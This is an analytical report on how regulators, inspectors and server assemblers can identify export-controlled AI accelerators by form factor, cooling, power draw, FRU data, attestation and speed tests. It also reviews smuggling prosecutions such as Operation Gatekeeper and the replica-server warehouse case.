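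Products like this are unlikely to disappear, because many data centers can't easily house the alternatives. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Quad-Blackwell Dual-Grace GB200 NVL4 AI HPC Superchip At SC24* (2024) reports that Nvidia justified the H200 NVL by saying more than 70 percent of companies' installations are air-cooled and below 20 kilowatts. ServeTheHome describes the MI350P as AMD's first accelerator card since 2022. When AMD announced the MI350P, Nvidia had not put its own current high-end server chip on a card. The module rule would have worked better in early 2026, when the older H200 NVL was the main high-end accelerator card on sale, than it does now.

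### Heat sinks and display sockets

An assembler could easily tell an MI350P from an RTX 5090 by sight, but it is unclear whether the visible differences would work as a general rule. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is a useful third case because it is a data-center card with a graphics chip.

| | MI350P | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | RTX 5090 (Nvidia's own version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 267 mm | 267 mm | 304 mm |
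| Height | About 111 mm | 112 mm | 137 mm |
| Thickness | Two slots | Two slots | Two slots |
| Rated power | 600 W | 600 W | 575 W |
| Cooler | Heat sink without fans | Heat sink without fans | Heat sink with fans |
| Display sockets | None | Four, disabled | Four |
| Memory | 144 GB HBM3E | 96 GB GDDR7 | 32 GB GDDR7 |
| Approximate TPP | 18,400 | 8,000 | 6,700 |

The gaming card is the largest of the three and has the lowest TPP. Size isn't a reliable sign, though, because other companies build their own versions of the RTX 5090 with different dimensions. Nvidia also sells a workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000, the Max-Q, which has the same outer dimensions as the Server Edition but has a fan.

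The lack of fans is a much better sign. A server has a row of powerful fans that blow air through all its cards, so a server card needs only a heat sink. A desktop computer has weaker airflow, so a high-power card needs its own fans. All six data-center cards in the test are fanless, and both gaming cards have fans.

Display sockets are a less reliable marker. According to ServeTheHome's *The AMD Instinct MI350P is a HBM PCIe AI Accelerator* (2026), neither the MI350P nor the H200 NVL has any. But Nvidia's data sheet for the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (2025) lists four DisplayPort connectors. The workstation builder Puget Systems explains in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB* that these are disabled at the factory because Nvidia considers the card a data-center product. The L40S also has four sockets. An inspector would have to switch a card on to learn whether its sockets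 work.

Adding either sign to the module rule reduces the number of misses:

| Rule | Products flagged | Missed, performance standard | Wrongly flagged, performance standard | Missed, market standard | Wrongly flagged, market standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special module only | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Special module, or card without display sockets | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Special module, or card without fans | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

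With the fanless sign, the rule sorts all 18 products correctly by the market standard. That score overstates the rule's accuracy, because the sign was chosen after looking at the products. By the performance standard, the rule still misses the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 and wrongly flags the H20.

Some products outside the list also break the fanless rule. The rule would miss the Workstation Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which has fans but, according to a comparison by Nvidia, has the same memory and 600-watt rating as the Server Edition. Its TPP is also about 8,000. The rule would wrongly flag Nvidia's P100 card from 2016, which has no fans but a TPP of only about 300. A server company that handled many older or smaller cards would get a lot of false positives. A workshop can also replace a card's cooler, so the rule is more useful for new cards than for used ones.

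Connectors for links between cards are also visible, but they don't help in the most important case, telling the MI350P from the RTX 5090, because neither card has such links. The H200 NVL has NVLink connectors along its top edge, where a bridge can join up to four cards. The Gaudi 3 card has similar contacts for a board that links four cards, according to Intel's *Gaudi 3 PCIe Product Brief*.

### Weighting the count by sales

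The product count gives the H100 PCIe and the B200 equal weight, although they aren't equally important. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of chip sales, with a power rating for nearly every chip, which can be used to roughly weight the products for some of the rules. The tables in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* include chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. They run to late 2025, and the first three quarters of that year are the most recent with complete data.

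Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. The companies sold about 7.7 million chips in those nine months, with the computing power of 9.7 million H100s. Without the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which both have a TPP below 4,800, the totals are 7.1 million chips and 9.6 million H100-equivalents.

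| Rule | Share of the 16 covered products caught | Share of chips sold caught | Share of computing power caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 50% | At least 90% | At least 93% |
| 1,000-watt | 38% | 31% | 57% |

The module rule does far better when measured by sales than by number of products. Epoch AI doesn't separate H100 and H200 cards from modules, so the table counts them all as cards, the worst case, because the rule would miss them. It also counts all the other chips as being on modules or custom boards. That is reasonable for Nvidia's B200 and B300, most of which go into racks with 72 accelerators, and for Google's and Amazon's chips, which the companies put on their own boards. It is less certain for Huawei's chips.

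These results overstate how well the module rule works, because Epoch AI's data leave out many of the products that the rule misses. The estimates exclude gaming cards and treat sales of the L40, a close relative of the L40S, as zero, and the MI350P did not yet exist. For example, if customers also bought 3 million gaming cards as powerful as the RTX 5090 in the same nine months, the module rule could miss up to 37 percent of covered chips and 18 percent of their computing power.

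The 1,000-watt rule catches less than a third of the chips but more than half of the computing power, because the chips above the threshold are the fastest. Most of the chips it misses are Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI lists at 380 watts, and Amazon's Trainium2, listed at 500 watts. These two total about 3.2 million chips.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90 percent intervals that span roughly a factor of two. As a partial check, Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, whereas Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If the Blackwell figures are scaled up to match, the share of chips that the 1,000-watt rule identifies rises from 31 to about 35 percent. Measuring computing power by TPP would also slightly raise the share of computing power the rule identifies, because H100-equivalents don't count the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

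A liquid-cooling rule based only on how Nvidia and AMD offer each chip would have caught none of their products in 2025, because neither Rubin nor the MI455X was on sale. A rule based on the finished system would have caught most Blackwell accelerators, because the 72-accelerator racks need liquid cooling. Blackwell made up 29 percent of the covered chips and 54 percent of their computing power, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate exactly how many went into those racks, so the data are not good enough to calculate the exact share this rule would have caught.

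From January 2024 to September 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, or 21 percent of all the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI counted. If a company assembling a typical mix of Nvidia modules had treated them all as above the performance limits, it would have been wrong about at least one in five. These false positives would have meant many unnecessary checks for the company. Together, though, the H20s had the computing power of about 224,000 H100s, 2.4 percent of the Nvidia total, so the errors would barely have affected a regulator's estimate of total computing power.

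Weights from 2025 will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling about every nine months. Google's newer TPU v7 could become a particular problem for the 1,000-watt rule because Epoch AI lists it at 960 watts, just under the threshold. Broadcom, which makes the v7, shipped only about 51,000 of them in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, its quarterly TPU shipments had reached roughly 800,000 chips, averaging 2.5 H100-equivalents each. The v7 has about 2.3, so many of those chips were probably v7s.

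## What board and server assemblers can see and check

A server maker orders accelerators by name, receives them with part and serial numbers, and runs them at full load before shipping. It rarely has to guess what a chip is from its shape, unlike an outside observer, who may have only a module or card to examine. But a dishonest supplier can falsify some of this information, and some assemblers never see the accelerator itself.

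### Assembly levels and the companies at each one

Before L10 (a working server or tray) and L11 (a complete rack) comes level L6, at which a company solders the packages, connectors and smaller parts onto a circuit board. Chu, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe who does this work for Nvidia's 72-accelerator Rubin rack in *Vera Rubin – Extreme Co-Design*:

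| Level | Result | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | Circuit board with its parts soldered on | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn |
| L10 | Working tray | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron on automated lines; some smaller companies by hand |
| L11 | Complete rack | Various ODMs and branded server companies |

Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are Taiwanese original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build servers that other companies sell or use. Large cloud companies often buy from them directly. Companies such as Dell and Lenovo sell servers under their own names, built in-house or by an ODM. A rack integrator does only the last stage, installing servers in racks. Many companies do several of these jobs. Wiwynn (2026), which works with Wistron, offers everything from board design to rack integration and validation, and Supermicro (2026) sells under its own brand and has its own design and manufacturing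 operations in the United States.

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives the research firm IDC's market shares for servers of every kind. Servers with accelerators brought in about 69 percent of the revenue. ODMs selling directly to users had 53.9 percent of total server revenue, down from 60.6 percent a year earlier. Dell had 13.4 percent, Supermicro 6.1, Lenovo 5.1, HPE 3.5 and the Chinese company IEIT Systems 2.4. IDC credits revenue to the seller, so a Dell server that an ODM assembled counts as Dell's, and the ODMs' share of the factory work is probably higher than 53.9 percent.

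For AI servers alone, Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026) gives Foxconn roughly 40 percent of the world market. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn tops 40% AI server share, CPO leadership in sight* later put the share above 40 percent. The figure is probably Foxconn's own and may use a different definition of the market from IDC's.

The companies' headquarters are much more concentrated than their factories. *How Wistron's early Nvidia bet made it an unsung winner* (Gordon, 2026) lists Wistron facilities in Taiwan, mainland China, Vietnam, Malaysia, Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and the Czech Republic, as well as two complexes near Fort Worth, Texas, for Nvidia systems. Wiwynn is increasing its investment in the United States and Malaysia (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment*). Foxconn and the French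 company Bull plan to make Rubin racks in Europe (Chen, 2026, *Bull and Foxconn to build Nvidia's latest AI servers in Europe*). In China, the ODM Huaqin plans to expand aggressively in AI infrastructure, according to the June edition of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026).

### One eight-accelerator server in the factory

Suppose a factory is building a liquid-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 modules. The purchase order names the baseboard, so an employee can look up the B200's TPP, about 36,000, well before the modules arrive. The price is also a clue, because the average server with graphics processors cost nearly $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC, compared with nearly $13,000 for one without accelerators.

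When the baseboard arrives, staff typically scan its label and match the part number to the order. They also record the serial numbers of the baseboard, its modules and the finished server together, because the factory needs them for repairs and warranty claims. The same record would let an investigator trace a module to the server it shipped in.

By then, the engineers have finished the power design, so a supplier would find it difficult to substitute a much more powerful module without the factory noticing. Eight B200s need 8,000 watts, and the processors, network cards and other parts need additional power. A server designed for eight 400-watt modules could run eight B200s only if someone capped their power.

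The cooler must also match the module. In this server, a worker mounts a cold plate on each module and connects it to the cooling loop. Before switching the server on, a technician tests the loop for leaks, typically by filling it with compressed gas, closing the valve and watching for a pressure drop. SemiAnalysis lists a maximum operating pressure of 5 bar and a minimum burst pressure of 15 bar for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and expects no change for Rubin. The technician learns almost nothing about the chip from this test, because a loop that cools ordinary processors can use the same pressures.

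The final test is much more informative. During burn-in, the factory runs the finished server at full load, often for many hours, so that weak parts fail before the customer receives them. The factory chooses the workload and the power settings, which an inspector in a data center usually doesn't know. If a B200 and a B300 both reached their rated power, and their sensors had the 2 percent accuracy that the OAM specification recommends, the B200 would read 980 to 1,020 watts and the B300 would read 1,078 to 1,122. The factory could therefore tell them apart by power alone, but it could not tell a B200 from AMD's MI350X, since both are rated at 1,000 watts.

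A tester measuring Rubin's power draw would also have to record the power setting, because SemiAnalysis confirms that the 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt versions are the same hardware.

Burn-in is also an opportunity to measure computing speed, which is closer to what the export rule limits. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations by the standard method. For n = 16,384:

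2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion operations

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 performs fewer than 300 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so it needs more than 8.8 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.029 seconds (29 milliseconds) for this multiplication. A B200 would take about 4 milliseconds at its peak rate. Real programs don't quite reach the peak, but the B200 could run at a seventh of that rate and still finish within 29 milliseconds. An H20, which is below the threshold, would take about 59 milliseconds if its 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate.

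A module that finishes the test in less than 29 milliseconds is above the threshold, regardless of its label. A slower result is inconclusive, because a power cap, overheating or poor software can slow down a covered chip. A 4-bit test on matrices full of zeros could overstate Rubin's TPP by more than 40 percent. Nvidia advertises up to 50 petaflops for Rubin at 4 bits, but SemiAnalysis explains that the chip approaches this figure only when it can skip zeros. The dense figure is 35 petaflops.

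### Reading a chip's identity

With the server switched on, an employee can also read the data stored in the module's own memory. This is called field-replaceable-unit (FRU) data because technicians use it to identify parts they can replace on site. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* lists 13 named fields, including the maker, product name, part number, serial number, manufacturing date, firmware version and TDP. It also provides six fields for other data. A management controller in the server reads the data through its own connection to the module, so the employee doesn't need to start the operating system.

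Reading a module's product name and part number is faster and far more specific than inferring the model from its form factor, power draw or cooling. An H20 module looks like an H100 module, but the two have different product names and part numbers. The employee still has to look up the TPP, because none of the 13 named fields contains peak performance or an export classification. A maker could put the TPP in one of the six extra fields.

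FRU data is only stored text, and the OAM specification doesn't require a cryptographic signature on these fields, so a supplier with the right tools may be able to rewrite them. A matching model name on the label, the invoice and the FRU data is therefore weak evidence against fraud, because the same supplier could have changed all three. The factory can get better evidence by asking the chip's maker whether it produced a module with that serial number and which model it was. The supplier may still have copied the number from a genuine module, so the maker should also check whether the number has turned up elsewhere.

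The specification requires secure boot, in which permanent code in the chip checks the firmware's signature every time the module starts. Only someone with the maker's private key can produce a valid signature, so a supplier can't simply install altered firmware that reports a lower wattage, unless it finds a flaw in the protection. But secure boot works inside the module and doesn't prove to the factory which chip the module contains.

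Attestation can provide that proof. The maker puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, the factory sends it a random number. The chip uses its private key to sign the number along with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the factory checks the signature against the certificate. The number is different each time, so a supplier can't replay an old answer.

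| Evidence | How a dishonest supplier could falsify it | Depends on cryptographic keys |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, label | Print another model name | No |
| FRU data | Rewrite the stored text | Not under the OAM specification |
| The module's own power readings | Alter the firmware | Yes, through secure boot |
| Measured speed | Slow the chip down | No |
| Attestation | Steal a key, or pass the factory's request to another chip | Yes |

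The factory can verify the power readings with its own meter. Measured speed is unusual because a supplier can only fake it downward, by making a fast chip look slow. A slow chip can't be made to finish a large calculation quickly.

Attestation identifies the model only if the maker's certificate or records connect the key to a model. A dishonest supplier could also modify a server to forward the random number to a weaker, genuine chip somewhere else, though the factory can prevent this by testing the module in its own server with no outside connection. The OAM specification only recommends attestation, so a module can comply without it. Nvidia (2026) says that its Vera Rubin rack has hardware-level attestation, which it offers to customers as a way to detect tampering. An export check would use the same mechanism to identify the model.

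A supplier trying to pass off a covered chip as a weaker one could say that attestation is broken or unavailable, so it probably would not attack the cryptography. If the declared model normally supports attestation, the factory should hold the module until it has an explanation.

### When physical markers add something

An honest factory with an honest supplier gains almost nothing from physical markers, because it can look up the part number. If it received an SXM baseboard instead of the graphics cards it ordered, its staff would notice because the board wouldn't fit.

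Markers are more useful to an outside inspector, who may not have access to the ordering system or any reason to trust it. IDC's revenue and price figures imply that companies sold about 510,000 servers with graphics processors in the second quarter of 2026, and about 4 million with no accelerator. In a plant with a similar mix, the inspector could quickly find the most important production lines by looking for special modules and large cold plates. The inspector would still have to open some ordinary-looking servers, because a standard air-cooled server can hold eight MI350P cards.

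An inspector could also compare a plant's declared output with the electricity it uses for burn-in testing. Foxconn's main US production hub can make 2,000 AI server racks a week in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. If these were all Rubin racks drawing 227 kilowatts each, and each ran at full load for one day, about 286 would be under test at any time, drawing 65 megawatts in total. If a plant declared a tenth of that output but drew nearly as much power, its operator would have to explain the discrepancy.

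The one-day test is an assumption, so the inspector would need the plant's real test times. Factories can also change how they use power. Nvidia reports that Wistron simulates burn-in environments to plan stress tests at its plants worldwide, and that its simulation work has cut facility power demand by 20 percent through better rack arrangement. Electricity use is therefore a rough check on how many accelerators a plant tests, and it doesn't show which ones.

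Markers can also help with an undeclared chip that is missing from the factory's records. It might be a module in an unlabeled crate, or a new custom accelerator whose maker has published no data sheet. Even without a part number to look up, a board that has a 54-volt supply and fast links to identical boards but no PCIe edge connector is very likely a data-center accelerator. Those features would justify holding the board for a speed test but not calling it covered, since the H20 has them too.

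The best marker for detecting a false declaration depends on what was misdeclared. If the paperwork lists gaming cards but the boxes contain SXM modules, an inspector can tell from their shape. If the paperwork lists H20s but the modules are H100s, shape doesn't distinguish them, but under full load the modules would draw up to 700 watts instead of 400. An MI350P declared as a gaming card would lack a gaming card's fans and display sockets. An inspector who suspects the factory should watch the test or run it, since a factory that falsifies its declarations could also falsify its test records.

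### Pre-built trays

Fewer companies may now handle the accelerators in Nvidia's rack systems as separate parts. In November 2025, J.P. Morgan analysts wrote that Nvidia planned to supply its partners with finished L10 trays for Vera Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*, the trays would include the processors, memory, network hardware and cold plates, and would probably account for about 90 percent of a server's cost. Partners would still install the power supplies and rack cooling, add management software, and assemble and test the rack. For the previous generation, Nvidia supplied the GB200 board with its main components installed, which Tom's Hardware puts at L7 to L8.

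The information was unofficial. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025), when an analyst raised it on Wistron's earnings call, the company said that it was still handling the work, and that the reported change would have no major impact and was generally positive for its business. This is compatible with the analysts' report, because Nvidia could sell the trays and still pay Wistron to build them.

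Tray production became more concentrated in 2026, but less than the analysts had predicted. Many companies had assembled trays for Blackwell, using boards they bought from Nvidia. For Rubin, SemiAnalysis reported in February that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could automate the work. Smaller companies could have one of the three make their trays, or assemble them by hand, which the new design makes easier. According to Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification*, the tray design was still not final in March and Nvidia was trying to diversify its supply.

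The new Vera Rubin trays arrived slowly. Nvidia announced on May 31 that production was ramping up and that shipments would begin in the fall. In August, the supply chain was still relying on the older GB series, custom servers for Google and Amazon, and general-purpose servers to fill the gap before volume production (Lee, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, 2026). Supply remained limited in the fourth quarter (DIGITIMES, *4Q26伺服器出貨續強 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角*, 2026), although ASUS planned to ship more Rubin racks that quarter (EconoTimes, *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks*, 2026). Most AI servers built in 2026 were therefore probably older or custom designs.

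Rubin accelerators are also covered earlier in assembly than Blackwell ones. Workers attached Blackwell's cold plates at L10, but SemiAnalysis says they attach Rubin's at L6, right after the board is finished, and a single cold-plate assembly covers two accelerators, a CPU, the memory and the voltage converters. The workers who see the Rubin packages uncovered will mainly be those at Wistron's and Foxconn's board plants, and even there a heat spreader hides the dies. A worker at L10 or L11 has to rely on part numbers, FRU data, attestation and tests.

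Assembly is also much faster. Nvidia says its Rubin tray takes five minutes to assemble instead of two hours because it has no internal cables. A rack has 18 trays with four accelerators each, so 2,000 racks a week would need 36,000 trays. A factory running around the clock would need about 430 assembly stations at two hours per tray, but 18 at five minutes, not counting the time for tests. An inspector could watch 18 stations from one room, but would have only a few minutes to look inside each tray.

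Standardization makes trays somewhat easier to inspect. Cloud companies heavily customized the front half of the GB300 tray, but for Rubin they can change only the power module, the management module and one of the networking modules, all of which must fit Nvidia's dimensions. In October 2026, Nvidia also gave key Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*). Inspectors could compare trays with these designs, but publishing them may also help more companies build trays, which would partly reverse the concentration at L10.

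### How many sites to watch

Nvidia says that more than 350 factories in 30 countries are working on Vera Rubin. That number covers its whole supply chain, including companies that may make only a cable, a coupling or a metal frame, so far fewer places handle finished accelerators. In Taiwan, where Nvidia counts 150 supply-chain partners for Rubin, the company says that rack components come together from 25 factory sites.

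The same announcement names 29 companies as system builders or as software and storage partners for Rubin. About 19 of them build servers, and most of the rest sell storage or software. A regulator could choose among several groups to watch:

| Group | Approximate size | What the regulator could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Rubin suppliers | More than 350 factories | Supply of every major part | Where the finished accelerators go |
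| Board makers (L6) | Two main companies | How many Rubin boards exist | The final customer |
| Automated tray makers (L10) | Three companies | Most Rubin trays, if smaller companies build few by hand | Trays that smaller companies assemble |
| Server and rack builders (L10 and L11) | About 19 named companies | Which customer gets each system | Later resale, and builders that Nvidia doesn't name |

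There are far fewer companies than sites because each large ODM can build in several countries. Racks are heavy, which is a reason to assemble them near the customer. Gordon reports that AI servers can weigh more than six tons and are hard to transport by air or sea. L11 work may therefore spread to more countries even if tray production stays with three companies.

A list of sites would need frequent updates. Nvidia booked all the capacity of Wistron's new plant in Zhubei, Taiwan, through 2026 as soon as the plant opened. Wistron then leased a nearby textile factory to convert for AI servers. A regulator that visited only the plants on the previous year's list could miss a site like the textile factory. Requiring each company to report new production sites would help, but a company with something to hide might not comply. The regulator could compare the reports with board shipments from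 the L6 plants, since those boards have to go to an L10 site.

It is best to count Nvidia's rack-scale accelerators as boards and to identify their buyers once the racks are finished. If the three large tray makers reported how many boards they received and how many trays they shipped, a regulator could check whether any boards went missing in between. A single site can handle many accelerators. Foxconn's US hub, for example, would ship 144,000 a week if it put 72 in each of its 2,000 weekly racks.

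Watching Nvidia's boards and trays would still miss many covered chips. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (April 2026) forecast more than 2 million AI servers that year, just over 70 percent of them with GPUs. The rest use custom chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, which have their own boards and trays. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD sells the accelerator board for its Helios rack and the assemblers add the main memory themselves, so they keep more of the tray work. Nvidia's eight-module servers and accelerators on PCIe cards don't need a Rubin tray either. For these products, a server maker still receives the accelerator as a separate part and can check its label, FRU data and performance before installing it.

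## Rebuilt cards, false labels and servers diverted after assembly

After an accelerator leaves the factory, its owner can change the cooler, the label and even the circuit board around the chip. Peak performance depends on the chip, so a chip covered by export controls generally stays covered when these outward signs change. Smugglers have also moved unaltered accelerators by putting a false description on the shipment or a false customer on the paperwork.

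### New boards, adapters and repairs

Workshops in China rebuild gaming cards for use in servers. In the best-known example, they move the chip from an RTX 4090 to a new board with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. They replace the bulky gaming cooler with a blower, a single fan that pushes air along the card and out at one end. The rebuilt cards are thin enough for several to fit side by side in a server, and the extra memory lets each one run larger models.

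The extra memory does not affect the TPP, so the rebuilt card is covered, as the original was. It now resembles the L40S, a data-center card with the same die design and the same amount of memory. But its blower is a type of fan, so a rule that flags only fanless cards would miss it, as it misses the original. Memory size is a better clue, because Nvidia never sold an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes. An inspector who switches the card on and sees an RTX 4090 with that much memory can conclude that someone has altered it.

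Rebuilding could matter more legally for a gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800, which is covered only if it is designed or marketed for data centers. A workshop that puts such a chip on a server card is selling it for data centers, but the test is based on the chip maker's design and marketing, and it is unclear whether the workshop's own design and marketing would count.

Adapters like the SXM2 one that Benchoff studied let a data-center module fit an ordinary PCIe slot. An observer then sees a PCIe connector instead of a baseboard with a row of identical heat sinks. The module keeps its outline and the connectors underneath, but the adapter and cooler may hide them. SXM2 adapters matter little for the export rule, because it doesn't cover the P100 and V100 modules they hold. Hobbyists and resellers also use adapters for SXM4, the format of the A100, which the rule covers.

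Independent shops in China repair A100s and H100s, which the United States first restricted in 2022. A repaired H100 module looks like any other H100 module and needs the same power supply, but its identity records may be wrong. FRU data is stored in the module's memory, so if a shop moves a working package to a module from a broken unit, the repaired module will report the broken unit's serial number, although a key used for attestation stays with the chip.

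| Change | What disappears | What appears | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming chip on a new board | Large cooler with several fans | Thin card with a blower, unusual memory size | PCIe connector, 12-volt supply |
| SXM module on an adapter | Baseboard, links to other modules | PCIe connector | Module outline, connectors underneath |
| Repaired accelerator | Reliable match between chip and serial number | Replacement parts, sometimes another unit's FRU data | Form factor, supply voltage, power rating |

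An inspector running a factory speed test would get about the same result before and after any of these changes, as long as the new cooler and power supply are adequate.

### Relabeled accelerators in Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, US authorities announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that smuggled Nvidia accelerators to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026.

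The Wire China reports from court documents that Hsu ordered 300 Nvidia baseboards from Lenovo for $55.6 million. They carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, which is eight accelerators per baseboard, at about $185,000 a board. Lenovo already knew what hardware it was selling, so it would have learned nothing from measuring the modules. The payments were more revealing, because a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million two days before Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount.

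Recognizing the hardware mattered more in a related part of the case. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, conspirators bought Nvidia accelerators through intermediaries who falsely claimed the customers were in the United States or countries that needed no license. Workers at US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export paperwork allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts.

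The false labels were meant to deceive officials, since the conspirators still needed to know what they had. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to direct the inspectors not to say the goods were going to China. A new label doesn't change a part's shape, stored data or speed, so a trained inspector could still identify it. Gong and Yuan were in custody on conspiracy charges when the Department of Justice announced the operation. Gong faced up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20.

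### Replica servers in a warehouse

A larger case, from March 2026, involves complete servers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment without naming the American manufacturer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the manufacturer is widely believed to be Supermicro, which is not a defendant. The defendants are the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun.

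According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their end user. A logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The manufacturer had built the servers and could easily recognize them, but the information about who would use them was false.

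The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas, to fool inspectors checking that the real servers were still in Southeast Asia. During an audit in August 2025, the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a US government inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

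An inspector who identifies servers by shape and label can therefore count some that contain no working accelerators. Replicas would fail any test that required them to run, because they can't draw the right power under load or finish a large calculation. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, switching on a single one would have exposed the scheme. If only a tenth were replicas, an inspector would need to test 22 randomly chosen servers for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one replica (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A storage warehouse might not have a suitable power supply, so the inspector might have to test the sample elsewhere.

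Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that Sun's sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

### 130 servers for a site without enough power

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges over 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the nine people charged include one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China:

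| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to mainland China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

Nvidia and Supermicro already had strict controls on these sales. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and agree not to resell. Staff also had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants claimed to have done this inspection while knowing that the declared site, a data center run by Chief Telecom, didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers.

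The electricity shortage would have been easy to calculate. If each server had eight B300s at 1,100 watts each, the accelerators alone would need:

130 × 8 × 1,100 W ≈ 1.14 megawatts

The processors, fans and other parts would probably bring the total to at least 1.5 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling. Someone who compared that figure with the site's spare capacity could have seen that the servers weren't going to run there.

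When Taiwanese prosecutors detained the first three suspects, they said the export declaration also gave a false name for the goods and a false destination, a country in Northeast Asia (Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*). The main charges are breach of trust and forgery, and prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants.

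Supermicro says it helped the authorities and that its original sale, to an authorized reseller, followed checks stricter than the government required. It adds that products can pass through several later buyers outside the manufacturer's direct control. Even a maker that correctly identifies every chip in a server may not know where later owners will send it.

### Who notices a false customer

The buyers in these cases wanted particular accelerators, so the sellers had reason to identify them correctly. Sellers who advertise openly have the same incentive. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reports on a reseller that advertised the servers as B300s to Russian customers. Form factor, power draw and cooling can help identify an object, but they don't show where it is going or who will use it.

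Information about the customer can be more useful. In a Tampa, Florida, case, the supposed buyer of the accelerators was a real-estate company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a real-estate deal. In another US case, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of companies in Thailand. Export rules restricted the chips in 600 of the servers. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Supermicro alerted law enforcement, and the attempted purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024.

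Payments can raise similar doubts. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a prosecutor describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the company received more than $176 million in ten months from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies don't usually need AI servers, so a bank or supplier that saw those payments had reason to ask who the real customer was. Lui is also charged with conspiracy to violate export-control laws and conspiracy to launder money. The allegations remain unproven.

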